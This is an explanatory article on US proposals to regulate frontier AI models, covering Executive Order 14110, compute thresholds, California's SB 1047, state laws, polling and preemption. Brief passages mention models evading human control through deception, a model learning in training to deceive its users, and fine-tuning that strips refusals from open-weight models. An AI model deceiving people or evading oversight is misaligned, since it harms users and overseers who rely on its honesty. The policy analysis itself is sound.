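# Regulating foundation models in the United States: proposals for rules on the most powerful AI and their cost to innovation

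## What "common-sense" regulation of AI models means in the United States

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, American lawmakers, companies and researchers have tried to write rules that apply only to developers of the most capable ones, called frontier models. Supporters tend to call their own proposals common sense, and opponents tend to reply that the rules would hurt innovation. Each side uses its phrase to mean several different things, and it is hard to judge a bill without separating those meanings.

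### How developers build and release foundation models

A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, the developer's software feeds the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. It repeats this over trillions of words. The total number of arithmetic operations is called the training compute, and most US bills use a compute figure, borrowed from a 2023 executive order, to decide which models count as frontier models.

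After this first stage, the network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. So the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and rewards the outputs that human or automated graders prefer. This second stage produces an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

Other companies then build on the trained model. A firm that sells software to hospitals might give it standing instructions, connect it to patient records, or continue the training on the firm's own documents (fine-tuning). This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Thousands of products can therefore depend on one model, and a flaw in it can reach all of them. That is the main reason for regulating the developer. But the developer cannot foresee most of what its customers will do, which is why some people would rather punish misuse than regulate models.

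The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide after a Commerce Department directive (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and modify them. Researchers can inspect the model, and small companies can use it without paying for each request. However, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would therefore come close to banning open-weight release, while developers of closed models could comply through engineering.

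### Who asks for common-sense rules

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she faulted the federal government for "failing to implement common-sense regulations that protect the public". The law firm Morrison Foerster quotes her in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Hochul meant binding duties for the biggest developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

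Others also present their positions as a reasonable middle, but those positions differ. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wants Congress to bring order through legislation but fears "excessive regulation that would hand China the keys to the 21st century", as he wrote in an opinion article on his office's website. The policy writer Dean Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) is a model statute that pairs transparency duties for frontier developers with a three-year "national learning period", meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. OpenAI published its own framework in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes that framework for describing how federal law should displace state law in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or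 the institutions that would assess models.

Leading AI developers and their backers are funding opposite sides of this disagreement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network of campaign groups that promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation". Anthropic, which sells products similar to OpenAI's, gave $20 million to Public First, a nonprofit that campaigns for safety and transparency rules, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

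### What the public wants

Large majorities of Americans want more regulation of AI. How large depends a good deal on the question.

Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, from May 15 to 18, with a margin of error of 3 points. Interviewers asked which view came closer to the respondent's own: AI regulation should prioritize "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation", or "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". The first option won by 80% to 19%. The question is about as direct a test of the trade-off as a single question can be, but its wording assumes that there will be regulation and that safety and innovation conflict. Respondents who favored innovation also had to endorse more risk to the public, which few people will do.

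For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a plainer question. In June and July, it asked 1,320 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" in regulating AI. Overall, 68% said too little, 22% about right and 8% too much. Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) said too little. The overall share saying too little had been 65% in the spring, but the increase is within the margin of error.

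Neither question mentions frontier models, audits or any bill, so neither can show support for a particular law. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to actual proposals but uses a weaker method, an opt-in web panel of 1,007 likely voters. Support for federal oversight was lowest, at 59%, when respondents were asked about government testing of top models for national-security risks, and highest, at 78%, when they had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. Half of the respondents would let states regulate until Congress acts, another 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them.

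Many people evidently want the government to regulate AI but do not expect it to write good rules. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to handle it responsibly, as The Next Web reported in *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

### Five regulatory tools

Nearly every American proposal combines some of the same five tools. They differ in how much they leave to the developer's own judgment.

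Disclosure rules leave developers the most discretion. The developer publishes a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and often a transparency report with each new model. Most US bills define catastrophic risk as a risk of at least about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The government does not approve the framework, but it can punish a company for failing to publish one or, under some laws, for breaking it. Incident reporting rules also require developers to tell the government by a deadline when something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. Officials then learn of incidents that a company might prefer to keep quiet, though only those the company has noticed.

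In an outside audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. Legislators have gone back and forth on whether to require one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks for frontier models, six of them state bills. Its paper *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how audit requirements were added to and later removed from both New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, while Illinois kept one in its SB 315. One practical reason for the hesitation is that an audit is only as useful as the standard the auditor applies, and the field has few settled standards for judging whether a frontier model is safe enough.

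Liability works through the courts after harm occurs. A statute may impose a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm, and let the attorney general or injured people sue over a breach. This approach needs no expert regulator, and it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no rule lists. It works badly when the damage exceeds what the company could pay or when nobody can trace it to a particular model. People often disagree about whether a developer that has followed the safety rules should be shielded from lawsuits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that compliance should bring no immunity and no presumption in the company's favor.

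The strictest form of regulation gives the government power to approve or block a model's release. The government could require a license for every frontier model before release, or issue an emergency order against a single model that officials consider dangerous. The "kill switch" in California's failed SB 1047 was related but different, because it required developers to be able to shut down their own models. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included that requirement.

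CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what leading companies already do became law. The enacted laws are therefore cheap to comply with for companies that already followed these practices. Because the laws require little that is new, much of their value lies in making voluntary promises enforceable.

### Four versions of the innovation worry

"It will hurt innovation" can mean at least four things, and the five tools do not raise them equally.

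One cost of regulation is compliance, which requires staff, lawyers, tests and paperwork. Much of this cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A safety program that costs $1 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a developer with $1 billion in revenue and 10% at a startup with $10 million. Supporters of frontier rules respond to this concern with coverage thresholds, the amounts of compute, revenue or spending below which a rule does not apply.

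A rule that costs developers little money can still delay their models. If a review takes three months, users get each new model, and any benefits it brings in medicine or software, three months later. Disclosure rules should cause little delay, since a developer can write its report while it finishes the model. Requiring approval before release can delay a model directly, and so can an audit if the developer has to wait for the result.

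Another problem is legal uncertainty. A company can budget for a clear rule, but courts may take years to define "reasonable care", and a cautious firm may hold back a model that the law would have allowed. People on both sides use this argument. Caleb Knapp, writing for a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, complains in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the absence of a federal statute leaves developers without clear obligations. He has a point, because a company with no federal rule still faces state laws, ordinary negligence suits and, since June 2026, the possibility of a sudden federal order.

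The last version is that rules may favor rivals. These may be large American firms, which can absorb the fixed costs and may even welcome them as a barrier to newcomers, or Chinese developers, whom American regulators can hardly reach. Exempting small companies eases the first fear but not the second, since the firms competing with Chinese laboratories at the frontier are the ones the rules cover. Tom Swartz notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have both made the China argument. His firm, Change Research, put the trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority still preferred stricter rules, though a poll cannot show whether the American lead is really at stake. CSIS found that the European Union's regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. This weakens the China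 argument somewhat, because American developers that sell in Europe already have to deal with stricter rules than the ones they face at home.

### Who can make the rules

Congress has the broadest power. It can regulate commerce among the states, create an agency, set penalties and decide whether to override state law. But it has been slow, and others have acted first.

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and no statute gives any agency general authority over frontier models. The Commerce Department therefore used export controls in June 2026. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. The president can direct agencies quickly by executive order, but an order cannot give them powers that Congress has not granted, and the next president can revoke it.

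States can pass laws to protect their residents that apply to any company doing business there. A developer will rarely build a separate model for New York, so a rule in one large state can affect what the company does everywhere. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described California and New York as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree.

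Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt expressly, by naming the kinds of state law it is displacing, and courts sometimes conclude that federal rules are thorough enough to leave no room for state law. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling does not. An executive order is a much weaker tool, since a president cannot simply cancel a state statute. President Trump's order of December 2025 therefore set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous.

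The usual argument for a federal ceiling is that, without one, the country could end up with fifty different sets of state rules. Knapp replies that California, New York and Illinois have built on one another's work and are producing something close to a national standard. The CSIS comparison largely supports him on frontier models, although it also found disagreements over definitions and scope. His reply is weaker for AI law in general, where states have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects. How much of this broader state law a federal frontier bill should preempt has become one of the hardest questions in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a strong federal law to preempt only state rules on the exact functions it takes over, and a weak one to preempt nothing.

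### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the first federal rule for the most powerful models. |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047. |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| July 2025 | The Senate strips a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. |
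| September 2025 | Newsom signs California's SB 53. |
| Fall 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing before deployment. |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws; Hochul signs the RAISE Act about a week later. |
| June 2026 | The White House creates a voluntary federal review of new models before release. |
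| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft of the Great American AI Act. |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both. |
| July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315. |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan put forward the FRONTIER Act. |
| Early December 2026 | Congress has enacted none of these federal bills. |

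## Executive Order 14110: the first federal rule for the most powerful models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order covered many subjects, and one section set the first federal rule for frontier models, requiring their developers to tell the government what they were training and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. State bills still use its cutoff for frontier models, 10^26 operations of training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes this cutoff as the first real example of a compute threshold.

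### What the order required

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

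Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the weights, and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. This section of the order did not let officials block a release or order changes to a model.

The definition alone would have been hard to apply to a model that did not exist yet, so the order set numerical thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own technical conditions. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Policy papers, including the CSIS comparison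 of state bills, sometimes confuse this measure of speed with the 10^26 threshold, which counts total operations. A cluster that just met the speed threshold would need about eleven and a half days at its theoretical maximum to perform 10^26 operations.

Biden relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense and collect information from it. The act was a reasonable fit for a reporting rule but would have been a much weaker basis for a licensing system.

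Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on his first day in office, January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). He called Biden's policy "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

There is little evidence that the order caused paralysis or had any other effect. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute, estimates the training compute of publicly known models. In its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. Companies planning such models still had to file reports while the order was in force. But by these estimates, no model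 available to the public had exceeded the threshold by then, so the order's short life provides almost no evidence of what a lasting version would have cost or whether officials would have used the reports well.

### The case for regulating the model

In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most capable foundation models need their own rules, and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. They estimated that the computing for one such model would cost around $100 million. The contributors came from universities and think tanks but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so employees of some companies that the rules would cover were helping to design them.

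They argue first that a developer may not know what its model can do. As the developer adds compute in training, the model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. Language models went from hopeless to competent at some kinds of arithmetic, at unscrambling words and at answering questions in Persian. A developer cannot test for every possible skill, and more can turn up after release. Users discovered, for instance, that models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step.

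Some researchers think the sudden jumps in models' abilities come from how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement looks sudden. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems right for a regulator, because it matters little that an ability grew gradually if nobody could tell beforehand when it would become usable.

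Nobody can tell which users to watch without knowing which dangerous ability will appear. Rules for hospitals and banks will not stop a criminal who rents access to a chatbot. Users keep finding ways around models' refusals, and weights can spread further than the developer intended. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time and running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one.

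The paper's proposals could also benefit companies that build on other firms' models, because when a developer fixes a flaw, its customers do not each have to fix it themselves. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively expected this to help small firms innovate with more confidence. They accepted that, other things being equal, any cost imposed on developers slows innovation.

All of this works only while there are few frontier developers, which the paper lists as an assumption. It adds that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how the models are used and prepare defenses. The assumption has held up well so far. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten.

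Anderljung and colleagues wanted the government to develop safety standards, collect information and enforce compliance. They thought licenses could be justified for the riskiest models but would be excessive for the models of 2023, none of which seemed to have the abilities they feared. Biden's order adopted the proposal to collect information. The danger has since become less hypothetical. CSIS links the Trump administration's growing interest in safety to Anthropic's Mythos, a model reported to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

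### The case for regulating uses, or relying on the courts

Many people would rather regulate uses of AI than the models themselves. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not a chatbot wrote the fraudulent letter. A law against the harmful act leaves developers free to experiment and doesn't restrict the many users who do nothing wrong.

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan reject this view for frontier risks, although Ball's model statute, which pairs transparency duties with limits on state law, might suggest that he would support it. They point out that if an AI model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect the problem and may be its victims. They also doubt that legislators can list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology in advance.

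Their other complaint is about cost, and their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that affect access to things like jobs, loans and insurance. Unlike a rule on frontier models, the bill might have applied to an employer that only advertised a job on social media. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, it defined a decision so broadly that the employer might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

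The example is somewhat unfair to use-based rules in general, because a narrower law, such as one on AI that reads medical scans, would burden far fewer businesses. But that law would not address a model that helps someone build a weapon either. Since use-based and frontier rules mostly deal with different problems, the narrower law's lighter burden is not much of an argument against frontier rules.

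Ball also argues, in *Be It Enacted* on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that Congress needs no new AI liability statute for at least the next few years. He writes that the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, already lets people seek compensation when AI harms them. He thinks AI companies lack the protection that Section 230 has long given internet platforms against many such lawsuits. Ball had changed his mind since earlier in the year, when *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that developers who accept private certification be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

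One reply is that compensation comes too late for some harms, such as a pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to cover only models that could cause harm so serious that later remedies would not be enough.

In addition to relying on the courts, Ball includes transparency duties in his model statute. He sees enough evidence that frontier models can help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify what he calls modest action. These duties are close to the disclosure that Anderljung and colleagues asked for. They disagree mainly about whether the government should also set rules on how to reduce the risks, which Ball expects would do more harm than good.

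### How to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

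Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (500 billion) × (35 trillion) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold in Biden's order. With 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the developer would have had nothing to report under the numerical test, although the two models would be almost equally capable. Any fixed threshold has this defect, but it also lets developers know before training starts whether the rule will apply, which a test of the finished model cannot do.

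Epoch AI estimated that training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. It based the estimate on the parameter count and the size of the dataset.

The formula is simple, but the law has to define what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute used in a run that failed and had to restart. It is also unclear whether all use of a model should count as training if the model keeps learning while people use it. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another. Companies would also have a reason to choose the accounting method that keeps them below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting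 compute that would make this harder without discouraging developers from using compute for safety.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate than for the developer, because many companies publish neither number. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and the length of the training run, or guesses from the model's test scores. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the best estimates in its database should be accurate to within a factor of three, and the most speculative to within a factor of thirty. To know which models are above the threshold, a regulator therefore needs the authority to request this information from developers.

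### Whether compute is a good proxy for danger

Two papers from 2024 shaped this debate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but argued that what the developer must do should then depend on other evidence. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work.

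Efficiency gains support Hooker's argument, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026 and fall below the rule's threshold. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested a threshold that falls automatically as newer models do better on standard tests.

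A lower threshold, however, would cover more models that are behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, in two years the leading model will use 25 times as much compute as today's largest. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover many models that are no longer at the frontier, while some cheaper models below it become more dangerous. Raising the threshold would exempt more models that are behind the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the dangerous ones.

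Developers can also improve models in ways the formula barely captures. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has more time, and this extra computation happens after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line. They add that a developer can run hundreds of small models together, and that the combined system might be as dangerous as one large model. Caputo (2025) sees this as a practical loss for governments, because officials can track the resources that huge training runs need and use the size of a run to roughly forecast what the model will be able to do.

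The order also left a gap for small specialized models. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. It generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Such a system needs far less compute than a chatbot. The order's lower threshold only partly closed the gap, because it applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences and would not have covered a chemistry model. Anderljung and colleagues would leave narrow systems to separate, targeted rules, which makes sense because people who build a system to find toxins know what they are building.

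Even among the largest models, compute is a rough guide. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Few models are known to exceed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25, the European Union's threshold, but gives estimates above 10^26 for only two of them, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, with a likely range that extends well below 10^26. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3, have no estimate. Epoch's later summary lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. In 2025, Epoch projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027,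 with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is roughly right, a rule written for a handful of models will soon apply to dozens unless someone raises the threshold.

The argument for using compute as a first filter still holds despite these problems. Some false alarms are acceptable when the filter only triggers a report, as in Biden's order, but they would matter far more under a law that made developers wait for permission.

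One could instead define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would address the actual concern, but a developer could not know its duties until it had trained and tested the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the developer would also have a reason not to test too thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would make it subject to the law.

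### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law define which companies it covers, rather than which models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where the law supervises the whole bank because its products change constantly and depend on how the bank is run. A new drug stays much the same after approval, so it makes sense to regulate the drug itself.

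Under this approach, a company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running, so the law does not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, as it would if every new model required a report. The rules can also cover dangers that do not belong to any single model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a rival government that steals a training method. A high enough spending threshold exempts startups, which is probably the approach's greatest attraction for anyone worried about innovation.

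A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, such a split would be easy to spot. Dangerous models from firms that spend far less are a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution if dangerous abilities spread widely, but they maintain that the leading companies would still need their own rules.

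Revenue is easier to check than research spending, and it shows which companies can afford to comply. But a revenue threshold can miss important developers. Ball's example of a company that ought to disclose its safety plans is Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and intends to release no product until it has built "superintelligence". A threshold based on research spending could cover such a company years before it had any sales.

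| Threshold | Main advantage | What it can miss | What it can cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know before training whether it applies | Efficient, small or specialized models | Ordinary models, as computing gets cheaper |
| Cost of training | Adjusts for the falling price of computing | Dangerous models that are cheap to train | Expensive models with modest abilities |
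| Company revenue | Spares firms that cannot afford compliance | Well-funded laboratories without a product | Large firms that do little frontier work |
| Research spending | Follows the scale of a firm's AI work | Dangerous models from smaller developers | Costly research that poses little danger |

Lawmakers can combine these tests. California's SB 1047 kept the 10^26 threshold and added a training-cost threshold of $100 million, so that cheaper computing would not gradually bring small developers under the law. Many later bills use compute to identify frontier models, then reserve the heavier duties for large frontier developers, which also exceed a revenue or spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. It protects small companies but keeps the weaknesses of the compute test, because a rich company whose models all stay below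 10^26 remains outside the law.

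## California's SB 1047: safety duties, liability and a veto

Biden's order required frontier developers to report what they were building. SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and it would have let the state sue those that did not. The legislature gave the bill final approval on August 29, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

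In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" that turned existing voluntary commitments into law. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Both descriptions fit parts of the bill, because the safety plans it required were close to what leading companies already wrote, but the liability, the shutdown duty and the checks by computing providers were new.

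### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the number of operations every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amount, which would only have risen with inflation. No public model seems to have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

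Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned another company's covered model would have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. At that rate, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million, so the $10 million test would have made no difference until computing became much cheaper or the agency lowered the operations threshold. A software firm that spent $50,000 adapting a model for hospitals would have been far below both thresholds.

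### What developers had to do

Before training a model, the bill required a developer to protect the weights from theft, build the ability to shut the model down, and write a "safety and security protocol", which later laws call a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request.

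The bill's safety duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other "grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties.

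Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" such harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The same rules applied to a model that a developer kept private but used for its own work, beyond training and testing. The developer made these judgments itself, without needing official approval, but could have to defend them in court.

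The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and could not have punished employees who took concerns to the state.

The bill also required companies that run very large computing clusters to take precautions when a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model. They had to verify who the customer was, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to cut the customer off. According to CSIS, European Union legislators never considered obligations of this kind, or a mandatory shutdown power, when they negotiated their AI Act.

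### Penalties and the August 2024 amendments

The bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the state's main remedy would have been a court order to comply. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which after a catastrophe could have been far larger than the penalty. Computing providers and auditors would have faced smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation.

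Earlier versions of the bill were harsher, and much of the criticism people still repeat was aimed at them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the last big round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table draws on that list and the final text.

| Subject | Before the amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
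| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements of compliance | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Mostly limited to harm or an imminent threat |
| Choice of tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
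| Small fine-tuning projects | No permanent exemption | Permanent exemption below $10 million |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |

The change from assurance to care probably mattered most. A developer required to give assurance may be at fault whenever its model turns out to be unsafe, while one required to take care is at fault only if it behaved worse than a reasonable company would have. Under the bill, courts were to consider, among other things, whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with similar models. This comparison rewards a company for matching its rivals' precautions, but it would work badly if the whole industry were careless.

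### An open-weight model that a stranger modifies

Critics worried most about open-weight models. Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* reported their fear that developers would stop releasing these models because of what other people might do with them.

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train an open-weight model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A stranger downloads the weights, spends $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove the refusals, and has the model attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

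The stranger has committed several crimes but has no duties as a developer under SB 1047, because $5,000 is far below the bill's $10 million threshold. The damage is large enough to count as critical harm, so the state would turn to the company, which also has more money.

To hold the company liable, the attorney general would have to show that it had broken one of its duties, most likely the duty of reasonable care, and that its model had caused or materially enabled the attack. Calvin illustrates the second condition with an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, in which case the original developer has not enabled anything. That argument is unlikely to help the company, since hardly anyone who misuses a $150 million model could have trained one. A better defense, which the bill accepted, would be that the model only repeated information an ordinary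 person could have found elsewhere. The company might also argue that the attacker could have used another free model, but the bill did not make clear whether that was a defense.

Whether the company took reasonable care would have depended largely on what it had tested. Its protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. Developers know that fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply, so a company that tested only the model with its safeguards intact would have had a weak case. Its case would have been much stronger if it had removed the refusals itself, found that the model still gave attackers little help, and only then published the weights. If the model had proved dangerous without its refusals, the bill would in practice have ruled out open release, because the company could not have fixed the copies afterward.

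The bill's drafting makes the case less certain. It placed many duties on developers for "covered model derivatives", but it counted fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the stranger's version is not a derivative. The state could answer that the original model was covered and had materially enabled the attack, and that testing for modifications makes little sense if cheap ones don't count. That seems the better reading, but a company's lawyers could not have been sure that a court would adopt it.

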